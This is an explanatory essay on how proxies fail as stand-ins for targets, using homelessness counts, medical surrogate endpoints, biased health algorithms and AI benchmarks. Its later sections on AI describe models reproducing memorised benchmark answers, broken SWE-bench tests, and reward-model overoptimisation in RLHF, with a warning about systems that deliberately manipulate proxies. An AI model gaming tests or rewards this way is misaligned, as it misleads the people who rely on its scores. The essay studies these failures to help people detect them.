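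The freedom to choose also makes silent substitution easier. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* that it is tempting to define a concept by what is easy to measure. They tested whether AI could help people write better definitions. For each of two concepts, an expert compared two AI-written specifications with one that the researchers had adapted from a published paper. For hate-based rhetoric, all three scored 1 out of 5 for clarity. For digital empathy, the version written from a single prompt scored 4, the adapted one 2, and the one from a more elaborate system of AI agents 1. Each concept had only one judge, who was also a co-author, so the scores are weak evidence about which method is best. They are still some evidence that a detailed, neatly organised specification can be unclear.

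#### Stating the quantity before the method

To find out whether its programme *caused* the fall, the city needs more than a definition of homelessness. In *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), the sociologists Ian Lundberg, Rebecca Johnson and Brandon Stewart ask researchers to state the *estimand*, the exact quantity they want to know, before they choose a statistical method. Otherwise, researchers may run a familiar regression and report the coefficient as the answer to their original question when it answers a different one.

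A theoretical estimand has two parts, a quantity defined for each person and the group it applies to. For the city, the quantity could be whether someone would sleep outside next November with the programme, compared with whether they would without it. The group could be the 400 people in the first count. Suppose 60 of the 100 people who got housing would have found a room without the council's help. The programme then got 40 people indoors instead of 100, but the two November counts would be the same either way.

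If the group were everyone at risk of losing their home, it would also include people whom the city had saved from eviction and who never appeared in a count. The counts can't show either effect, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the programme. Lundberg and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state the assumptions they make when they use observable data to estimate such a quantity. A clearly stated estimand lets other people see those assumptions, though it doesn't make them true.

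### Check that the sharper concept is still the same one

A definition that settles every borderline case has usually changed the concept a little. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap called replacing a concept with a more exact one *explication* and gave four criteria for judging it. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and as simple as the other criteria allow. By "fruitful" he meant useful for formulating general laws. His example was "fish", which used to include whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept because cold-blooded animals that breathe through gills have much more in common than animals that merely live in water. Carnap accepted a considerable loss of similarity for gains like this.

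Carnap's criteria need care when the danger is silent substitution, because a proxy often does well on them. "The number of people asleep outside on one night in November" is more exact and simpler than "the number of people without a secure home". It may even be fruitful for a researcher who studies how the weather affects where people sleep. Greaves's imagined redefinition of poverty, in terms of owning a particle accelerator, is also exact and simple, but its complete lack of similarity to the old concept rules it out. The city therefore has to be stricter about similarity than Carnap was, and to ask whether a definition is fruitful for the purpose that led people to adopt the aim.

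P. F. Strawson (1963) thought that explication could miss the point altogether. Someone puzzled by an ordinary concept wants to understand that concept, and a philosopher who offers an exact replacement has changed the subject. Strawson compared this to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that they wish they understood the human heart. The objection is strongest when people already care about something under its ordinary name. A resident who asks whether fewer people in the city are homeless doesn't want an answer about a technical term the housing department has just invented.

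One current answer is that a topic is broader than any exact meaning. Herman Cappelen (2018), in *Fixing Language*, argues that people can go on talking about the same thing while the range of cases a word covers shifts. In ordinary conversation, two people who disagree about whether a hostel is a home can still talk sensibly about homelessness. But Cappelen's answer sets no sharp limit on how far a meaning can shift before the topic changes, so it won't settle a difficult case.

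In *The Revisionist's Rubric*, Michael Prinzing (2018) proposes instead that a revised concept continues the old one if it serves the same function. The city can check this, because a definition that counts people as helped when wardens leave them outside in another town can't serve the function of preventing deaths from cold, though it would serve that of satisfying shopkeepers. The test is therefore only as good as the evidence about what the function was, and it gives two answers if there were two functions.

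The city may not need to settle this philosophical dispute. It could show people who supported the original promise the proposed definition and a list of the cases it treats differently from ordinary usage, then ask whether they accept the definition. If they don't, the council can still vote openly to pursue the new aim under a new name.

### Decide whether the remaining readings matter

These steps may leave more than one reasonable reading of the aim, and there may be no fact about which one was intended, as Greaves argued about the scale of well-being. In that case, the city should list the readings and work out what each implies.

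Suppose that of the 100 people the council housed, 80 have their own tenancies and 20 have rooms that the council pays for only until spring. Nothing has changed for the 600 people in hostels and on sofas. The table shows how many of the 150 people missing from the count qualify as helped under each reading.

| What the city wants to reduce | People helped | Total before and after |
|---|---|---|
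| People sleeping outside in the city | 150 | 400 → 250 |
| People from the first count sleeping outside anywhere | 100 | 400 → 300 |
| People from the first count without a lasting home | 80 | 400 → 320 |
| Everyone without a lasting home, including those in hostels and on sofas | 80 | 1,000 → 920 |

The city has reduced homelessness by 37.5%, 25%, 20% or 8%, depending on the reading of "homelessness". The last two figures describe the same 80 people, but the 8% is a share of a larger total that includes people in hostels and on sofas. If the council publishes a single percentage, it should say which reading it chose.

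The council may not need to make that choice to decide next year's budget. Suppose it can afford one of three plans. More wardens would move 90 people to other towns. New flats would give lasting homes to 60 people who sleep outside. Help with rental deposits would do the same for 120 people who live in hostels or on sofas.

| What the city wants to reduce | Wardens | Flats | Deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
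| People sleeping outside in the city | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| People sleeping outside anywhere | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| People sleeping outside who have no lasting home | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Everyone without a lasting home | 0 | 60 | 120 |

The flats serve the last three aims better than the wardens do. So if the minutes and the councillors' answers to the separating cases rule out the aim of merely clearing the city's own streets, the council can reject the wardens without deciding exactly what homelessness is.

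The choice between flats and deposits depends on whether the original promise covered people in hostels and on sofas. A better November count would not settle this, because the volunteers only look outside. If the promise left the question open, the councillors have to decide now whom they want to help. They should record the decision, so that next year's officials don't infer it from the count.

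## Testing whether a measure can stand in for the target

A council that has decided which people it wants to help still has to find out whether its November count tracks how many of those people it helps. Medical researchers have a similar problem, because it can take years to see whether a treatment saves lives. They often use a *surrogate*, an early or easy measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters, such as tumour size for survival.

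### Why correlation is not enough

Suppose a new drug suppresses arrhythmia, an irregular heartbeat, in heart patients. Without the drug, the arrhythmia is suppressed in 20% of patients. Of those patients, 3% die within a year, compared with 6% of the rest, so the overall death rate is 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 6% = 5.4%. The drug raises the share with suppressed arrhythmia to 80%. A researcher who applies the same death rates to the new shares predicts a death rate of 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 6% = 3.6%. But the drug also harms the heart in another way, which adds four percentage points to everyone's risk.

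| | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia suppressed | 20% | 80% |
| Deaths if suppressed | 3% | 7% |
| Deaths if not suppressed | 6% | 10% |
| Deaths overall | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Deaths rise by 2.2 points instead of falling by 1.8. Rechecking the correlation among treated patients would not reveal the problem, because those with suppressed arrhythmia still die less often than the others, by the same three points. A doctor can use the correlation to judge which patients are in most danger, but not whether this drug makes them safer.

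Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, call this the *surrogate paradox*. A treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. One possible cause is a direct harm like the one in the table. Another is a shared cause, such as a scarred heart that produces both the arrhythmia and the deaths. Suppressing the arrhythmia leaves the scar in place, so even a small side effect outweighs the benefit. The paradox can also arise when the drug suppresses arrhythmia in the wrong patients. For example, it might suppress a harmless arrhythmia in eight patients out of ten and provoke a deadly one in the other two.

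#### The CAST trial

Something like the invented example happened in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing the extra beats seemed reasonable. To test this, the investigators took patients whose extra beats could be suppressed with one of three drugs and randomly assigned them to receive that drug or a placebo.

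The investigators stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. According to Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on these drugs died over an average of ten months (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were about equally common in both groups, so watching for milder harms would not have given a warning. The investigators could not explain how the drugs caused the extra deaths.

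The trial continued with the third drug, moricizine, in patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the investigators stopped this part early too, because more patients on the drug died of cardiac causes in the first two weeks and a long-term benefit was unlikely.

### The Prentice condition

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter requirement than correlation in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A test for an effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. The central condition is that once you know a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment they received tells you nothing more about their outcome. In symbols, with outcome Y, surrogate S and treatment W,

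P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S).

The invented drug violates this condition. Knowing that a patient's arrhythmia is suppressed isn't enough to predict their risk of death, which is 7% if they took the drug and 3% if they didn't. If the condition had held, both columns of the table would have had the same two death rates, and the prediction of 3.6% would have been correct.

Researchers can check the condition with a regression that predicts the outcome from both the surrogate and the treatment. If the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect, the treatment's coefficient should be close to zero. For the invented drug, the coefficient would be four percentage points.

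Even a coefficient of zero doesn't prove the surrogate sound. Randomisation makes the treatment groups comparable at the start, but the surrogate is measured after treatment begins. Patients whose arrhythmia settles without a drug may have healthier hearts than those who needed a drug to suppress it. Comparing treated and untreated patients with suppressed arrhythmia would then mix the drug's effect with the difference in their hearts, which could create or hide a difference in outcomes. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* gives the neglect of common causes of the surrogate and the outcome as one reason that satisfying Prentice's criteria doesn't guarantee a causal link.

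The check also needs data on the outcome the surrogate was supposed to replace. Researchers with those data already know whether the drug worked, so they mainly want to use the surrogate for the next drug, which may have different side effects.

#### Comparing effects across trials

To judge a surrogate for a new drug, researchers can collect earlier trials and check whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome. Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, require that effects on the surrogate reliably predict effects on the outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, a paper on cancer trials, explains that patients with better surrogates can live longer even when treatments with larger effects on the surrogate don't extend life more, for example because a treatment's lethal side effects grow along with its benefits.

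A strong correlation across trials still leaves some risk. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues point out that if treatments typically have small effects on survival, a modest prediction error can mean that a treatment predicted to help actually does harm. *Five criteria for using a surrogate endpoint to predict treatment effect* (Baker, 2017) combines statistical criteria with medical ones. One medical criterion is whether the new treatment works by a similar mechanism to the earlier ones, which can't be determined from the earlier trials' statistics.

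Cancer medicine has plenty of evidence on how often surrogates mislead. Prasad and colleagues (2015) collected 65 published correlations between treatments' effects on a surrogate and their effects on survival, and 34 were 0.7 or lower. A correlation of 0.7 means the effect on the surrogate accounts for about half of the variation in the effect on survival.

Regulators use these surrogates anyway, because patients with few options can't wait. Under *accelerated approval*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a drug onto the market if it improves a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and the company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 such approvals for cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. More than five years later, trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life in 20 cases (43%). Some of the other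 26 had trials that were unfinished or had measured only another surrogate, so they can't all be counted as failures. But the FDA had converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, including at least nine for which trials hadn't shown either benefit.

The BELLINI trial, which tested adding the drug venetoclax to standard treatment for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, had a result similar to CAST's. The surrogate was *progression-free survival*, the time until the cancer worsens or the patient dies. Venetoclax nearly doubled the median, from 11.5 to 22.4 months. But at an interim analysis, 41 of 194 patients on venetoclax had died (21%), compared with 11 of 97 on placebo (11%). Deaths count towards progression-free survival, but many more patients had their cancer worsen, so the delay in worsening outweighed the extra deaths in the measure. The figures are early and the placebo group is small,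 but they show that a surrogate can mislead even when it includes part of the target.

### Combining several short-term measures

A treatment may work in several ways that no single surrogate captures. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines short-term measures by how well they jointly predict the long-term outcome. It uses an experiment that has recorded the treatment and the short-term measures, but not yet the outcome. It also uses older records that contain the short-term measures and the outcome, but not the treatment.

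Suppose a government wants to know whether smaller classes will raise the share of pupils who finish school. In an experiment, smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older records, a pupil's chance of finishing school rises by 0.5 percentage points for each extra point in maths and by 1 percentage point for each extra point in reading. The predicted effect on the share who finish is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points. The *surrogate index* is each pupil's predicted chance of finishing, and the method compares its average in small and large classes.

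The method needs three assumptions. The experiment must give a fair comparison, as it does if the researchers assign pupils at random. The short-term measures must together satisfy the Prentice condition. And pupils with the same scores and backgrounds must have the same prospects in the experiment as in the older records, an assumption called *comparability*. Adding measures can make the second assumption more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait advertisement that gets many clicks but doesn't make anyone want the product. Clicks alone would make it look successful, but combining them with time spent on the seller's website would be less misleading.

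#### The California job training experiment

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a 1980s programme that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, California, the experiment had 4,405 people in the treatment group and 1,040 in the control group. Over nine years, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to predict them from early employment, earnings and welfare receipt, using an index built from the records of 13,725 people at three other sites.

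| Data used | Early effect on employment | Prediction from the index |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| First 6 quarters | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| First 12 quarters | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| All 36 quarters (true effect) | 6.4 | – |

With a year and a half of data, the index's estimate came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result. Assuming that the early effect would last gave an estimate almost twice the true figure, because much of the effect faded.

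The close match is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the assumptions held. The researchers ran Prentice's regression check on the Riverside data. With six quarters of measures included, an effect of 0.4 points remained (standard error 0.8). This is consistent with no remaining effect, but also with one of about 2 points, nearly a third of the total effect.

The researchers' test of comparability failed. After adjusting for six quarters of short-term measures, long-term employment was 1.1 points lower in Riverside than at the other sites, with a standard error of 0.4. This gap doesn't necessarily bias the estimate. If it were 1.1 points for everyone, the predictions would be off by the same amount in both groups, and the error would cancel when the researchers compared them. The gap would cause bias if it varied with the short-term measures, for example if an early job in Riverside was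 less likely to last than one in Los Angeles.

Without the Prentice condition, the researchers could say only that the effect lay between −18.6 and 12.4 points. When they kept that condition but dropped comparability, the range was −7.6 to 19.4 points. In both cases, the data alone could not show whether the programme helped. Similarly, an index based on untreated patients would predict that the invented heart drug lowers deaths by 1.8 points, which would be wrong by four points because the index misses the drug's direct harm.

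Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have matched known long-term results. The library would save time for programmes that work like the earlier ones. Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, so early employment was a natural measure. A course that kept people out of work for a year while they learned a trade might look harmful on the same index, even if it led to better jobs later.

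### When nobody can observe the target

Researchers can't measure intelligence or mathematical reasoning directly, the way they can eventually count deaths or jobs. To test a measure of such a concept, they have to compare it with other imperfect measures. They are testing its *construct validity*, the degree to which it captures the concept it is said to measure.

*Convergent validity* means that the measure agrees with other measures of the same concept. To test it, researchers score the same cases by different methods. If a department's paper count measures research success, departments with high counts should also get high ratings from outside experts who read a sample of their work. The methods need to be independent, since two counts from the same database could agree because they repeat its errors.

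A measure has *discriminant validity* if it doesn't agree too closely with measures of something else. Large departments publish more papers, so a count of papers might mostly track the number of staff. Researchers can test this by also recording staff numbers and checking whether the count follows them more closely than it follows the target, and by comparing departments of the same size.

Size causes the same problem in tests of language models, the AI systems that produce text. Developers compare these models on *benchmarks*, which are sets of tasks with a scoring method, and larger models usually do better on all of them. Suppose two maths benchmarks have a correlation of 0.81 across many models, which looks like good convergent validity. If each also has a correlation of 0.9 with model size, size alone would produce a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Among models of equal size, a high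 score on one benchmark might not predict a high score on the other.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that statistical methods for extracting "capabilities" from many benchmark scores often extract language model size instead. It proposed a statistical model in which size influences capabilities, and capabilities and measurement error influence scores. On results from a public leaderboard, this approach removed a dominant factor that appeared to represent size, and it predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately than a method based on scaling laws. Keeping size as a cause of capability matters because, if larger models reason better, subtracting everything related to size would also remove part of the target.

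#### How well benchmarks justify their claims

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave evidence for construct validity, 35.2% compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

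An article can omit these checks and still present a good benchmark, so the figures measure how well researchers support their claims, not how many benchmarks are invalid. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the articles, and their agreement, adjusted for chance, averaged only about 0.52, where 1 is perfect. Bean and colleagues also left out many benchmarks that companies had released without peer review.

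Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. It uses numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a benchmark that reuses its questions won't show how well a model handles larger numbers. They consider GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, generally valid for its subject. But models score much lower on new problems of the same kind, probably because developers had trained them on some of the original ones.

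#### Tests that reject correct answers

A benchmark can also fail because its scoring is wrong. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports. A model proposes a change to the code and passes if the change satisfies automatic tests that the model can't see. Passing the tests is the proxy for fixing the bug.

OpenAI helped create the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models didn't reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, although the problem description never mentioned that name. In 18.8%,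 the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited problems, so it amounts to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. If a model could pass those only by guessing hidden requirements, an excellent programmer with no inside knowledge would score at most 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

Models have sometimes seen a benchmark's answers in training. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks, and that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. Remembered answers raised scores despite the flawed tests that lowered them, so a higher score might only mean that a model had seen more of the benchmark in training.

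OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The best models were passing 80.3% of the 731 public tasks. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least a tenth must be broken tasks that a model passed. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Reviewers who looked only at failed attempts would miss this fault, so an audit should include a random sample of passes as well as failures.

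### When health costs stood in for health needs

A proxy can be accurate on average but wrong for one group. US hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. They wanted to help the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care. This proxy seemed reasonable because sicker people usually cost more to treat.

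*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) used the algorithm's scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital to compare patients with the same score. The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. But at the score that led to automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Blood pressure, blood sugar and other test results also showed that their illnesses were more severe.

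Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because they had worse access to care and received less of it. The score therefore tracked access to care as well as need, which means it lacked discriminant validity. The researchers calculated that choosing patients by illness would have raised the Black share of those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

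The researchers then trained three new versions of the algorithm, changing only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group when the algorithm predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs, such as those from emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. The manufacturer confirmed the original problem in its own national data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it then tried predicting a combination of cost and health, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84%.

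A count of illnesses is also a proxy, since doctors can't diagnose someone who never visits them. Missed diagnoses would tend to make the measured gap too small, and the blood tests provide some independent support for the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues could find it because they had evidence of need besides cost. Anyone who checked only how well the algorithm predicted cost would have been reassured, because those predictions were accurate.

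Soon after the study appeared, New York's regulators asked the insurer UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the algorithm, to stop using it unless the company could show that it didn't discriminate. In 2024, the federal health department issued a rule that banned discrimination through such tools in health programmes receiving federal money. It also required providers to look for tools that use characteristics such as race as inputs. The cost algorithm did not use race, so a hospital could have done this search correctly and missed it. The hospital would have had to check what the algorithm was predicting to find the problem.

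### Which tests to run, and in what order

Once people have defined the target, they can start with the tests that are easiest to run and stop if the proxy fails one that matters for their decision.

| Test | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Look for ways the proxy could improve while the target doesn't | Knowledge of how the intervention works |
| Check the scoring by hand | A random sample of passes and failures |
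| Test convergent and discriminant validity | Several measures of the same cases, including likely rivals such as size |
| Compare groups that have the same score | Group membership and separate evidence about the target |
| Check the Prentice condition | One experiment that recorded the intervention, the proxy and the target |
| See whether effects on the proxy predict effects on the target | Many such experiments |
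| Keep checking the target while using the proxy | Direct observation of a random sample |

For the first test, *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* recommends asking whether there might be a direct harm, a common cause, or an effect on the wrong patients. These three questions come from the philosopher and statistician Tyler VanderWeele, and each covers one cause of the surrogate paradox. Answering "probably not" to all three is a reason for more confidence, but the answers are still judgements.

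The last test requires observing the target, which people adopted the proxy to avoid, but even a small random sample can be informative. Suppose the council visits 60 randomly chosen people it recorded as housed and finds all of them still in their homes. If more than 5% of the whole group had lost their homes, the chance of this result would have been less than 5%, so the record is probably not far wrong. A sample that size would easily miss a rare harm. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a set of guidelines for medical trials, therefore asks researchers to comment on whether a trial that uses a surrogate is large and long enough to detect harm. The council should also repeat its visits, because pressure to improve the record can make it a worse guide to who is still housed, even if it was reliable when first tested.

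## Deciding how far to optimise a proxy

A proxy can pass every test in ordinary use and still mislead people who optimise it much harder. A council that finds its count of housed people accurate still has to decide how much to sacrifice to improve that count. How far it can safely optimise the proxy depends on why it differs from the target.

### Choosing the top score when the only fault is noise

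Suppose each option's proxy score is its true value plus an independent random error, and both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The proxy score then has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 1,000 standard normal numbers averages about 3.24, so the highest proxy score among 1,000 options averages about 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.6. Value and error contribute equally on average, so the expected true value of the top-scoring option is about 2.3.

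| Number of options | Proxy score of the winner | Expected value of the winner | Highest value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

With more options, the winner falls further short of its score, but its value also keeps rising and stays at about 71% of the best available. This kind of noise is therefore no reason to stop early. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, credits Scott Garrabrant with observing that choosing the highest proxy score is still the best strategy when proxy and target are positively correlated normal variables.

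Picking the option with the highest score stops being the best strategy when some scores are much noisier than others. In Arbital's example, five actions are each worth 10, and their scores are typically off by 2. Another five are each worth −20, and their scores are typically off by 100. One of the bad actions will have the highest score about 90% of the time, so someone who picks the highest score gets about −17 on average, while someone who picks at random gets −5.

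The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what people expected beforehand, and to shrink noisy estimates more. The highest estimate among the bad actions is typically about 96. If people expected actions to be worth 0, give or take 20, they should shrink this to about 4, but leave a less noisy estimate of 12 for a good action almost unchanged. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls this kind of error the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat. But the remedy requires people to know how noisy each estimate is. If they underestimate the noise for a few options, a wide search will tend to pick from those options.

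Noise is also more dangerous when extreme errors are fairly common. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, distinguish *light-tailed* errors from *heavy-tailed* ones, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as they get larger. With normal errors, which are light-tailed, a proxy score of 10 most likely combines a value of 5 with an error of 5, which is about 70 billion times as likely as a value of 0 with an error of 10. Suppose instead that errors exceed any number x above 1 with probability 1/x². A value of 0 with an error of 10 is then over 30,000 times as likely as 5 and 5, so a very high score mostly indicates a very large error. With this proxy, searching more widely makes the choice worse. The top-scoring option out of 100 has an expected value of roughly 0.3, and the top-scoring option out of 1,000 has an expected value of less than 0.1.

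Kwa and colleagues prove that selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields options no better than average if errors are heavy-tailed and independent of value, and value has a sufficiently lighter tail. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a *weak* Goodhart's law, where over-optimising is useless, from a *strong* one, where it is harmful, and proves that the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and value determines which applies. Independent errors like those in the example only make optimisation useless. Optimisation does harm if the largest errors tend to occur on especially bad options.

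### Three other ways to lose the target

Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect of noise *regressional* Goodhart. They describe three other mechanisms:

- In *extremal* Goodhart, selection leads to conditions where the familiar relationship no longer holds. For example, someone learns from measurements near the ground how wind speed changes with height, then relies on that pattern above the atmospheric boundary layer, where it changes.
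- In *causal* Goodhart, acting on the proxy changes its relationship to the target. Someone who uses wind speeds to decide where to build windmills may build so many that they slow the wind.
- In *adversarial* Goodhart, other people with their own goals exploit the proxy. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it, and there ended up being more cobras than before.

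Manheim and Garrabrant note that the mechanisms often occur together, but each calls for different precautions. Extremal failures are hard to anticipate because, as *Embedded Agency* points out, behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up, so a record of steady improvement gives little warning. It makes sense to slow down when options start to look unlike any that people have checked. A small trial can reveal a causal failure if it is large enough to produce the effect (one windmill won't slow the wind much). Trials are less useful against adversarial failures because people may need months to work out how to exploit a reward.

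### What happens to the features a proxy omits

A proxy can also do harm without noise or anyone trying to exploit it, because improving what it includes uses up resources that other things need. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem for subset proxies, which leave out some of the features that true value depends on. In the model, true value and a cost function both increase with every feature, while the proxy increases with every feature it includes. Only states within a fixed cost limit are possible, and each feature has a lower bound.

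They prove that if maximising the proxy settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits must be at its lower bound. Suppose one of them were still above it. Reducing that feature slightly would free resources without changing the proxy, and using those resources to increase a feature the proxy includes would raise the proxy. So the state would not have maximised the proxy.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its true value to the designers is the sum of four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four features can add up to at most 100. Suppose no feature can fall below 0, and the site starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, so its true value is 16. The designers maximise a proxy, revenue plus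 engagement. If the two features in each pair stay equal, true value rises to 20, when all four features are 5. It then falls to about 14 as revenue and engagement rise to 7.1 each and diversity and well-being fall to 0.

#### When the final state is worse

The proof doesn't show that the final state is bad, because the omitted features might matter little. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition called *compactness*. It applies to the set of states that are within the cost limit and at least as good as some chosen level, ignoring the lower bounds. However low that level is, the set must include its own boundary and not extend forever in any direction. Roughly, a large enough change of any kind must either exceed the cost limit or be bad. If compactness holds, maximising the proxy eventually pushes true value below any given level, provided an omitted feature can fall low enough.

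Neth objects that the theorem shows only that maximising a proxy would be disastrous if omitted features could fall far enough, and perhaps they can't. Neth also objects that the compactness condition rules out any measure of value that has a minimum. If nothing can be worse than −100, every feasible state is at least that good, including states where one feature is as low as you like, so the set of those states is unbounded and therefore not compact. But a proxy can surely do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

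Neth proposes two conditions instead:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every possible state with the highest true value, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state where that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present state.

Maximising the proxy misses the best outcome under Minimal Balance, and under Actual Balance it eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. For the department that counts papers, Actual Balance means that its papers currently have some significance and that no number of insignificant papers would make up for losing that significance. Applying this condition only requires ranking states from better to worse, so it avoids the dispute over whether Harsanyi's utilities measure how much better one state is than another.

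#### Neth's example with numbers

Neth's example has two features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. True value is x + y. Neither feature can fall below 0, and together they must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True value is highest, at about 6.64, when both features are about 3.32. Maximising x alone reduces y to 0, so 2ˣ = 19 and true value is only about 4.25.

*Ideal proxy loss* is the highest possible value minus the value reached by maximising the proxy. In this example, the ideal loss is about 2.4. *Actual proxy loss* is the present value minus the value reached by maximising the proxy. From (3, 3), which is worth 6, the actual loss is 1.75. From (2, 2), which is worth 4, it is −0.25, so maximising the proxy improves things slightly. Minimal Balance holds in both cases, but Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3).

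These losses compare only end points. The next table shows true value during optimisation, assuming that x rises without lowering y until the cost limit forces a trade-off between them.

| Value of x | True value, starting from (3, 3) | True value, starting from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 3.58 | 6.58 | 5.58 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

From (3, 3), raising x to 4 leaves true value where it started, and raising x by the last quarter of a unit lowers it by 1.75. Stopping early also helps from (2, 2), where raising x to 4 increases true value by 2, but running the proxy to its maximum increases it by only 0.25.

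Neth suggests that it is worth finding and maximising the true value if doing so sacrifices no more value than the ideal proxy loss. This is correct if the alternative is to maximise the proxy. But someone who starts from (3, 3) and can stop at 6.58 would gain only about 0.06 by maximising the true value exactly. Neth's conditions also concern only where the process ends, so a department can't use them to work out how many years it can safely go on counting papers.

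### Overoptimisation in AI training

AI researchers have measured how true value rises and then falls as training continues. Much of this work concerns *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which developers train a language model to get high scores from a *reward model*, which is itself trained to predict which of two answers people will choose.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the target, so that they could measure the target at every stage. They measured the amount of optimisation by *KL divergence*, which takes the ratio of the trained model's probability of giving an answer to the original model's, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the trained model's answers. For picking the best of N answers, the usual formula is log N − (N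 − 1)/N, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers. The gold score rose roughly with the square root of the divergence, then levelled off and fell.

Noise may not be the only reason a proxy fails under optimisation. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so a reward model may learn to favour length. If it does, selecting answers by its scores produces longer answers that are no better. Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating their curves to systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which their models could not do.

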